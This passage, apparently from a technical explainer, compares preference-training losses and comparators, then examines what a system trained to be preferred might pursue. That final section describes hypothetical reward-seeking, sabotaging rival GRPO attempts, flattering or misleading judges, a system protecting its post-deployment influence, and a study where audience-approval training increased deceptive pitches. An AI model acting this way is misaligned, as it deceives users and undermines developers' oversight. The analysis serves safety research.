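χPO is an earlier loss that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL divergence. SquaredPO held up far better than DPO over four epochs, but a win rate of 51.0%, with an error of 0.7 points, means that its summaries were about as good as those of the untrained model. The highest figure in the table belongs to DPO after one epoch, though its lead over SquaredPO is within the error. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench the two were nearly level after one epoch, with DPO slightly ahead (29.6% against 29.2% on the length-adjusted win rate). Pipano and colleagues used settings that are standard for DPO and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so tuning might improve it.

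### Scoring responses one at a time

A loss on single responses can set a level directly. KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each response, such as a thumbs-up from a user. Its losses are

good response: λ × (1 − σ(r − z))

bad response: λ × (1 − σ(z − r))

where r is the implicit reward, z is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall, and λ can differ between the two kinds. A good response lowers the loss only by gaining probability relative to that reference point, so a falling bad response can't make up for a falling good one.

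That doesn't rule out displacement, because the model still uses the same parameters for good and bad responses. Razin and colleagues left open whether displacement occurs with KTO. Chen and colleagues' analysis groups KTO with losses that set the upward and downward pushes separately, but their ratio can still be wrong. Of the other losses in this group, DDRO left the safe range on Pythia-2.8B, while DIL-BCE stayed well within it on Mistral-7B. DIL-BCE's upward push approaches full strength as the chosen response's probability falls, whereas KTO's, like APO-zero's, fades far from the reference point.

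Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) go further in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO) and compute the exact level that each response should reach. DPO needed pairs because nobody can compute Z(x), the sum over all possible responses. QRPO replaces the reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's own responses to the prompt that score lower. For responses drawn from the reference model, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original reward was, so the sum becomes an easy integral:

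Z = ∫ e^(q/β) dq from 0 to 1 = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

The loss is then an ordinary squared error on one response:

loss = (q − β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))²

With β at 0.1, log Z is 7.70. A response better than everything the reference model writes has a target log-ratio of 10 − 7.70 = 2.30, so its probability should grow tenfold. A median response should fall to about 7% of its starting probability. Responses above the 77th percentile should gain probability, and those below it should lose probability.

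Under these targets, the probability of a chosen response should sometimes fall. The better of two samples from the reference model lies at the 67th percentile on average. The target for a response at that percentile is 36% of its starting probability when β is 0.1, and 113% when β is 1. A pairwise loss can't distinguish these cases, and an anchor would resist a drop in either case. QRPO needs a reliable reward model and enough samples from the reference model to estimate each quantile.

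### Better models or better curves?

Log-probability curves are easy to repair. The evidence that repairing them produces a better model is more mixed.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, filtering produced more refusals than adding an SFT term, even though the SFT term made the chosen responses more likely and filtering let them become far less likely. The researchers also point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless in that setting and needs no remedy.

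Chen and colleagues tested reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes at each step so that their ratio stays near the middle of the safe range. It estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer alone, and lengthened training of Mistral-7B only from about 11 to 11.4 hours. The results depend on how badly the original run went:

| Model and loss | Average without calibration | Average with calibration |
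|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.52 | 45.78 |

The averages cover six benchmarks. The uncalibrated DPO run on Mistral-7B scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science exam, about what guessing would give. Calibration fixed this failed run, but a lower learning rate might have done so too. Calibration changed little where training had already gone well.

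The evidence that Gate-DPO improves behavior is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models' answers 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, but on only 30 prompts. A sample of that size has a standard error of about nine points, so the lower figures could be due to chance, although all 32 comparisons favored the gated models.

The clearest gain from an anchor is in mathematics, where Pang and colleagues' SFT term added 11 points. A gain is to be expected there, because their chosen solutions had correct answers and most other ways of ending a solution are wrong. Preventing displacement seems to help when the lost probability would otherwise go to bad answers, or when training runs long enough to damage the model. A higher probability for the chosen responses isn't by itself a good reason to pick one loss over another.

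### Matching the remedy to the symptom

The cheapest remedies are a lower learning rate and an earlier checkpoint, and any new loss should have to beat them. If they aren't enough, the symptom suggests where to look next:

| Symptom | Remedy to try | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses fall, but generated answers are as good or better | None; keep checking samples | Rare bad answers may escape notice |
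| Answers get worse after the first epoch | Stop earlier, then try SquaredPO | SquaredPO may only preserve the starting quality |
| Refusals turn into harmful answers, and many pairs contain two similar responses | Filter by CHES score, or keep pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer | Most of the data may have to go |
| Correct solutions lose out to wrong ones | SFT term or DPO-Positive | Ties the model to the chosen wording; both responses may rise |
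| Chosen responses are worse than the model's own | APO-down, or DPO with early stopping; no SFT term | The pairs give a direction but no stopping point |
| Answers repeat themselves or end abruptly | Leave shared formatting tokens out of the loss | Covers only tokens the developer can identify |
| Unrelated responses fall while the likeliest output gains | Gate-DPO or reward calibration | Extra settings; little evidence on large models |
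| Both responses rise, including one the model must not write | Lower the weight of the SFT term | The chosen response may start to fall |
| Raters judged responses singly, or a trusted reward model exists | KTO for good-or-bad labels, QRPO for scores | Errors in the labels or scores become errors in the target |

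## Deciding which comparator a model should beat

The win rates in earlier sections had different comparators. Pipano and colleagues compared a model's summaries with those of the starting model, Zhao and colleagues used summaries written by people, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The choice matters because it can change which of two models looks better. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues trained several models to summarize text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The model trained with a reward model beat the SFT starting model 99.0% of the time. A model trained with their own method beat the starting model 98.2% of the time, but it beat the reward-trained model 59.8% of the time.

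### What preference data can justify

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone. They place two conditions on a score.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the model always writes y and the comparator always writes y₀. It requires the score to increase with the probability that judges prefer y to y₀. Prevalence-consistency requires the score of a mixture to be the average of its components' scores, weighted by how often each component occurs. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparators.

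Only one family of scores meets both conditions:

average of h(probability that judges prefer y to y₀)

The average is over the prompts, the model's responses y and the comparator's responses y₀, and h can be any strictly increasing function. The proof uses the fact that any model is a mixture of single responses. Prevalence-consistency therefore reduces the model's score to an average over single comparisons, and preference-consistency makes each term in that average an increasing function of the preference probability.

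If h(p) = p, the score is the ordinary win rate. If h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the score is the model's average reward minus the comparator's. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail prevalence-consistency because they weight pairs by how often they appear in a dataset, even if the model would almost never write the responses in them.

The choice of h can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A wins with probability 0.7 on every prompt, and model B wins with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.45 on the rest. Model B has the higher win rate, 72% against 70%. But with h(p) = log p, which penalizes low probabilities more heavily, model A scores higher (−0.357 against −0.404).

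Developers rarely have only preference data. They may also have answers that a program can check, ratings of single responses, or a list of things the model must never write. Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to evaluations that don't assume such extra information. But prevalence-consistency is also a substantial assumption, because it forces the score to be an average. Under the ordinary win rate, giving a dangerous answer once in a thousand responses can lower a model's score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who cares about the worst case has good reason to reject prevalence-consistency.

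### When the comparator doesn't matter

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that y beats y₀ is σ(r(y) − r(y₀)), which increases with r(y) whatever y₀ is, so the response with the highest reward is best against every comparator. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model writing only highest-reward responses maximizes the win rate against all comparators at once, for every choice of h.

That holds for single responses and for the unrestricted best model, but not for every pair of models. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. One model always writes the middle response. Another writes the worst response two thirds of the time and the best response the other third.

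| Comparator | Win rate of the steady model | Win rate of the mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst response | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Always the best response | 18.2% | 23.3% |

The mixed model has the higher average reward (0.732 against 0.693), but the steady model beats it 50.5% of the time. The choice of comparator can matter even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, because real models write both good and bad responses and a KL penalty stops them from reaching the unrestricted optimum.

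Without Bradley–Terry, there may be no best response at all. Suppose judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time:

| Comparator | A wins | B wins | C wins | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 60% | C |
| B | 90% | 50% | 40% | A |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. But consistent judges couldn't produce the cycle in the table. Each could agree with at most two of its three preferences, so the three rates would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so some judges must contradict themselves, as the language models in Chawla and colleagues' tests did.

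For whole models, the problem seems milder. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of three models were inconsistent on 4 to 8% of prompts, depending on which three it judged, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on more than 20%. Across 20 models, GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences formed no cycles when it judged each pair in both orders, but the models' ranking still changed with the baseline they were compared with.

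### The comparator inside a reward model

A reward model scores one response at a time, so it seems to need no comparator. In fact the training data supply one. Let w(z) be the share of response z among the responses that judges compared. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, Munos and colleagues show that every response y satisfies

Σ w(z) × P(y beats z) = Σ w(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's true win rate against the responses in the data, and the right side increases with r(y). The reward model therefore ranks responses by their win rate against whatever mixture the developer collected.

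Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the ranking matches the Borda count when every pair is equally common. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

If Bradley–Terry holds, the mixture doesn't affect the ranking. In the cycle, it decides which response comes first:

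| Responses in the data | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60% | 40% | 50% | A |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 53% | 19% | 57% | C |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 46% | 54% | 50% | B |

The judges and their preferences are the same in each row.

This can happen without a cycle. Suppose 60% of judges rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A's average win rate is 60% while B's is 70%, because B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs ranks B first. Without C in the data, the model would rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to added options among the known weaknesses of the Borda count.

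B may be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of judges rank A last. But the outcome depends on whether C was in the data, which the developer may have decided for unrelated reasons.

Judges can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who like A best pretend to rank B last, B's average drops to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people who label data a reason to misreport their preferences.

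These results assume that the fit reflects how often judges disagree about each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the fitted rewards respect majorities if a single person labels each comparison. In that case a response's Borda count is its number of recorded wins, so a response that wins every comparison comes first. But each "majority" here is one person's choice, which may differ from what most people would choose.

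Win rates also don't measure how much a preference matters to each judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously hurts the students who need them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone when the data omits something that affects the labels, such as the user's income.

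Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested a case with real data. In Anthropic's dialogues, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which standard applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness pairs scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. One trained on both kinds did so 25.1% of the time. The researchers propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. When they judged responses by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. They tested only how the reward models ranked responses and didn't use the models to train a chatbot.

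### A fixed comparator or one that learns

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the comparator explicit. The objective behind IPO is

maximize P(π beats μ) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where μ is a fixed policy, the source of the responses in the dataset. This is the reward objective behind DPO with a response's win rate over μ as its reward, so its solution has the same form. The comparator is at least known, but it may be a poor one. In the cycle, suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, μ always writes B, and τ is 0.1. The best policy writes A about 98% of the time and beats μ 89% of the time. A model that always writes C would beat it 60% of the time.

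Replacing the comparator with the newest model and training again doesn't solve this. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so training could keep cycling through C, B and A without settling.

Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the cycle, the equilibrium writes A one sixth of the time, B one sixth of the time and C two thirds of the time. A's win rate against that mixture is

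(0.5 × 1/6) + (0.9 × 1/6) + (0.4 × 4/6) = 0.5

and the same calculation gives 0.5 for B and C. No comparator can beat this policy more than half the time. The price is that it doesn't beat any of the three responses more than half the time either.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that judges prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on which responses the developer sampled. At each step, the language model writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the reward is the predicted probability that the language model's response wins. The opponent's log-probabilities are a weighted average of the current model's and the reference model's, up to a constant. With a KL penalty on both players, the equilibrium is unique, and they prove that an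 idealized version of the algorithm converges to it.

In the summarization experiment, the opponents that worked best were mixtures in which the reference model had a weight between 0.125 and 0.375. A model trained against the fixed SFT model beat the SFT model 94.3% of the time, less often than models trained against moving opponents did, and it beat the reward-trained model only 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, and they caution that the experiment illustrates their approach but doesn't establish which method is better.

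They also argue that an equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a single highest-reward response. It can when groups are of similar size and their preferences form a cycle. But with the 60% and 40% groups above, the equilibrium is to always write A, the response that 40% of judges rank last. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects the approach to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. More data won't settle whether to use this rule, which follows even narrow majorities, or the Borda count, which favors broadly acceptable responses.

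### A lower loss with fewer wins

Even with a fixed comparator, a better DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better win rate. The simplest reason is that probability can move to responses outside the data. In the earlier four-response example, policies one and two had the same loss on the pair of A and B, but policy two wrote D 90% of the time. Suppose judges always prefer A to the other responses, always prefer B and C to D, and have no preference between B and C. Policy one then has a win rate of 58% against the reference model, compared with 14% for policy two.

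Fresh samples don't remove the problem. Zhang and Ranganath consider three responses that follow Bradley–Terry. Judges prefer the best to the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time. Each comparison pits a new response from the trained model against one from the starting model. With beta at 1, the probabilities in their example give these results (the loss and win rate figures printed in the paper are different and don't match its probabilities):

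| | Best | Middle | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Model one | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.686 | 51% |
| Model two | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.860 | 78% |

Model two writes the best response eight times as often as the starting model, but its DPO loss is higher than the starting model's. Training cut the middle response's probability far more than the worst one's, so the implicit reward is now much higher for the worst response than for the middle one. That pair makes up only 10% of the comparisons but adds 0.33 to the loss. The DPO loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the judges' choices on every pair, whereas the win rate depends on how often the model writes good responses.

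The KL penalty doesn't explain the mismatch. In another of their examples, the model with the lower DPO loss has a slightly lower win rate and is also slightly further from the starting model. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that the mismatch is why it often helps to stop DPO after one epoch, before any sign of overfitting.

SFT on chosen responses has a different limit. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, they prove that the ideal result of SFT has a win rate over that model of

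0.5 + 2 × variance

where the variance is that of the responses' own win rates against the starting model, averaged over prompts. If the model writes many different responses and judges always agree on which is better, those win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/12 and the win rate is 66.7%. If judges find all the responses equally good, SFT gains nothing.

### Ease of optimization

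This seems to imply that developers should train on the win rate directly. Zhang and Ranganath tried this with Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's dialogues. For each dataset, they trained a judge model and used it both to relabel the pairs and for evaluation. They then ran reinforcement learning with three choices of h, four strengths of the KL penalty, and three sources of preferences: a reward model, a learned preference model, and the judge itself.

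Win rates over the starting model ranged from 33.8% to 70.5%, and 19 of the 72 combinations were below 50%. No choice of h, penalty or preference source was consistently best. Training on the true judge's preferences often did worse than training on those of the reward model, an imperfect copy of the judge. For example, with h set to the log-odds and the weakest penalty on Anthropic's dialogues, training on the judge's preferences gave a win rate of 42.0%, while training on the reward model's gave 70.5%.

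The final training loss was a much better guide to the test win rate. This loss is the training objective, a form of win rate with a KL penalty, not the DPO loss. It had a clear rank correlation with the test win rate (p = 0.00008), while the strength of the penalty (p = 0.13) and the source of preferences (p = 0.97) did not. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well the optimization succeeded mattered more than the exact objective. In their comparison of methods, SFT performed about as well as theory predicted, while standard reinforcement learning on a reward model fell well short.

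These results come from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, which is known to be hard to tune. With better tuning, differences between the objectives might appear that poor optimization hid here. Still, a developer with limited time would probably gain more from running several seeds than from searching for an ideal h.

### Selecting a checkpoint

A developer should select checkpoints by their win rate against a named comparator, not by the DPO loss. The comparator and judge should stay the same for every checkpoint, and the judge should see each pair of responses in both orders. The comparator should also be close in strength to the checkpoints. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, most of the trained models beat the SFT model more than 96% of the time, so those win rates did little to distinguish them.

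With 400 prompts, a lead of 2 percentage points may be due to chance. The checkpoint that scores best out of many will also look better than it is, so a final test on new prompts is worthwhile.

If only a few models are left to choose from, they can all be compared with one another. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a round-robin tournament, with Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the results, raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. For longer lists, the paper proposes matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, which takes about log₂(M) matches instead of M − 1 on a leaderboard of M models.

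No tournament can tell whether the winner is good enough. Suppose a judge cares only about correct answers and splits ties evenly, and two models make their errors independently. The win rate is then

0.5 + (model's accuracy − comparator's accuracy)/2

A model that is right 20% of the time has a 55% win rate against one that is right 10% of the time, and a model that is right 95% of the time has the same win rate against one that is right 85% of the time. The developer therefore also needs an absolute check, such as the share of correct answers on problems with known solutions, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, or ratings of single responses against a written standard. A checkpoint should have to meet a minimum on these checks whatever its win rate, especially where a response could win by misleading the judge.

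## Judging what a system trained to be preferred might pursue

A model can learn to produce misleading responses without aiming to mislead anyone, if misleading text wins some comparisons and training makes similar text more likely. Some researchers also consider the possibility that a more capable system might come to pursue its training signal as a goal and raise it in ways its developers didn't anticipate. Nobody has shown that preference training produces such a system, so any account of what it would do is conjecture. Still, the setup of the comparison would determine what such a system could gain and how.

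### Reward-seekers and fitness-seekers

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) define a motivation by its effect on behavior. An "X-seeker" is a pattern in a model's computation that favors actions it predicts will lead to X. The definition doesn't require a long-term plan or a part of the network that looks like a desire.

A reward-seeker favors actions it predicts will earn high reward in training. Reward-seekers belong to a broader class called fitness-seekers, which seek influence over the model's behavior once it is in use, or something that closely causes that influence, such as reward.

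Suppose developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, and the model can tell that they will train the behavior away if it accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, but an influence-seeker, which is a fitness-seeker but not a reward-seeker, would decline because it would lose its influence after deployment by accepting.

Mallen (2026), in *Fitness-Seekers*, briefly describes a "zero-sum" seeker, which wants its reward to be high relative to that of other attempts at the same input. This is the motivation closest to a pairwise loss, since a margin is also a relative score. But Mallen cautions that fitness-seekers of any kind are far from certain to arise.

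### How the comparison is set up

In DPO on fixed pairs, the model generates no responses during training, so it can't win a comparison or harm a rival. Training can still strengthen any pattern that separates chosen text from rejected text, including accidental ones such as using bullet points.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026) describes a proof that DPO puts some weight on features that happen to accompany the chosen response, even with unlimited data. In an experiment from the same paper, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained with ordinary DPO to choose between two hotels, using data in which relevant features, such as ratings, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as street numbers. The model chose poorly when the correlation disappeared or reversed. A system that pursued this training signal would be pursuing whatever features the chosen responses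 had in common, including irrelevant ones.

The model has more control when developers sample both responses from it. With two samples, GRPO weights the first by

r₁ − (r₁ + r₂)/2 = (r₁ − r₂)/2

and the second by the negative of that, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation. If a judge scores the samples 7 and 5, the weights are +1 and −1. Suppose both samples now flatter the judge, who adds 2 points to each. The weights don't change, so the flattery gains nothing. If only the first sample flatters, the scores are 9 and 5 and the weights are +2 and −2. Flattery therefore earns credit only while some samples lack it. Once every sample flatters, the comparison no longer rewards the habit, but a sample that dropped it would lose.

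This subtraction is harmless when each response's reward depends only on that response. The average update then still points toward higher rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The objective changes when the reward also depends on the other samples. For example, a developer using GRPO with two samples might give both a bonus for being different from each other. Both get the same bonus, so it cancels and has no effect on the update.

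Gao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model concentrate on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward. It reduced the error to 0.08.

If the reward is the judge's choice between the two samples, their chances of winning add up to one, so the model's average win rate against itself is 50% however well or badly it writes. A system that sought the highest total reward for both samples could therefore do nothing to increase it. If it instead sought reward only for the sample it was writing, it would try to beat the other one. As long as it writes the samples separately, it can do that only by writing something the judge prefers.

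Harming a rival becomes an option when one attempt can affect another's reward. Gao and colleagues prove that, in a group of K responses, GRPO's average update favors a response according to

its own reward − (its total effect on the others' rewards)/(K − 1)

Suppose four attempts at a task would each score 5:

| | Score of attempt 1 | Score of each other attempt | Weight on attempt 1 | Weight on each other attempt |
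|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four improve by 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt 1 improves by 3 | 8 | 5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Attempt 1 costs each of the others 3 | 5 | 2 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

Lowering every other attempt's score by a point helps attempt 1 as much as raising its own score by a point. Lowering only one rival's score helps less in a larger group. A 3-point drop in one rival's score is worth a 1-point improvement in a group of four, but only a 0.2-point improvement in a group of sixteen. Gao and colleagues compare this to spite in small biological populations, where an animal can gain an advantage by harming its competitors.

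In their experiments, responses affected one another only through the scoring formula. In Mallen's example, an attempt could also affect the others directly. If it found a way to sabotage them, GRPO would reinforce the sabotage. The attempts would need to share something, such as a machine or a set of files, so developers can remove the opportunity by isolating them. Developers could also remove the incentive by changing the update. Team-GRPO counts an attempt's effect on the others' scores at full weight and with a positive sign, so lowering three other attempts' scores by 3 points each counts as a loss of 9.

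### Scoring high, being chosen and becoming more probable

A high score, a win and an increase in probability often occur together, but a system could pursue any one of them without the others. A dangerous answer can win with a low score if the alternative is worse. If all eight answers to a mathematics question are correct, each gets the highest score, but GRPO reinforces none of them because every score equals the average. Under displacement, a response becomes less probable even though it wins.

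These targets would call for different behavior. A system that sought high scores would benefit from a generous grader. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) points out that developers could satisfy such a system with few resources and without modifying the deployed model's weights. A system that sought to be chosen wouldn't benefit from generous scores if the competing response received them too. It would need a better response, a weaker competitor or a judge it could mislead. A system that sought to make its behavior more probable would need a weight update that favored that behavior. Under DPO, whether an update does so depends on how the gradients of the two responses overlap, so being chosen might not be enough.

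Displacement also complicates the theory of fitness-seeking. In Mallen and Shlegeris's basic model, reward increases the influence of the patterns that produced it, but this can fail with a pairwise loss. Benign displacement doesn't contradict their theory, which concerns general tendencies rather than exact wordings. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, however, training weakened the general tendency to refuse.

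Mallen gives another case where reward and reinforcement differ. Some reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far an action's probability can change in one step, usually to about 20%. Once the change reaches that limit, a higher reward doesn't reinforce the action further.

### Whether a training signal becomes a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a system but usually doesn't make it a "reward optimizer", meaning a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still won't have been reinforced for thinking about the button. It also has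 a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could turn the robot into one that no longer puts trash away.

The argument seems at least as strong for DPO on fixed pairs. The model receives no reward for anything it writes, and the label only determines which way training changes the weights.

Turner argues that training can select for systems that earn high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward.

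Mallen and Shlegeris make a weaker claim, based on selection, that is harder to dismiss. They argue that patterns gain influence if they cause behavior that training reinforces, and that several kinds of motivation can cause such behavior equally well. One is reward-seeking, and another is a long-term goal that the system can reach only if developers deploy it, which gives the system a reason to perform well in training. A third is a "kludge", a collection of narrower motivations that together earn high reward. In a preference-trained model, a kludge might combine motivations to agree with the user, sound confident and use bullet points.

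New situations may favor the more general motivations. If none of a model's habits fits a new task but it can work out what the judge would choose, training strengthens that reasoning when the model's response wins. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models learning general rules instead of memorizing each text. But if developers use only a few kinds of judge, a few habits may cover every case. Habits also take less computation than reasoning about a judge.

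The intended motivation is at a disadvantage whenever the judge makes mistakes, because a model that always tries to be honest loses comparisons that a flattering falsehood would win. Training could still produce an honest model, since Mallen and Shlegeris stress that it doesn't push behavior all the way to the highest reward and that a model's starting tendencies also matter. They acknowledge that their approach would predict little if motivations depend heavily on the order in which training shapes them.

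Turner's robot may be a poor guide to language models in one respect, because a language model has already read about rewards and graders when preference training begins. Turner noted at the time that the essay hadn't analyzed the effects of pretraining. Pretraining could already have produced a computation that amounts to predicting which answer the judge would choose, and preference training could then strengthen it. This makes reward-seeking more plausible than in the robot example, but doesn't make it the default. Others reject Turner's view more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) cites the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

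A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes training the model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model's behavior follows those beliefs, that is evidence of reward-seeking.

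### Competing for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win an audience's approval makes its writing less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

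For each source, the model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two ways of training on the results. Rejection fine-tuning is SFT on the message the majority preferred and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each audience member thought of the two messages. The baseline in each case was the same model before training.

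The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. The gains in sales and votes are percentage points above an even split in a contest with the untrained model, so "6.3%" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in deception and disinformation are relative to low starting rates. In both pairs of figures, the gain also comes from a different training run than the harm. Results from the same run look like this:

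| Task and model | Training | Win rate over the untrained model | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
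| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. Each test set had 1,024 sources, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches, which could easily be chance. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation is about 13 more speeches. Qwen's flagged social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is too large a rise to dismiss as chance, but Llama's flagged posts decreased.

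The label "disinformation" is also broad. GPT-4o flagged any quantitative claim that wasn't in the source, whether or not it was harmful. In one example, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. In a sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

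El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. Averaged over both models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales again rose, by 18.0%, and populist language in speeches rose by 19.3%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 5.7%. The results therefore depend heavily on the details of the simulated audience.

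The gain in persuasiveness held with human participants, who preferred the sales pitches of Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people judging 49 products. The participants weren't asked to check the pitches for false claims.

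A simulated audience can show which messages win when nobody checks them against the source, but not whether false claims would keep working on real customers, who can return a product, read reviews or learn that a seller lied. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication and so reduce the problem.

The experiment also doesn't test a margin loss. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message, so no part of the loss pushes its probability down, and El and Zou leave DPO and GRPO to future work. They tested selecting a winner by comparison and then training the model to imitate it. They report no control run trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from training a model on its own writing. The model also need not have winning as a goal to produce these results, since imitating winning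 messages would be enough to spread whatever false claims they contain.

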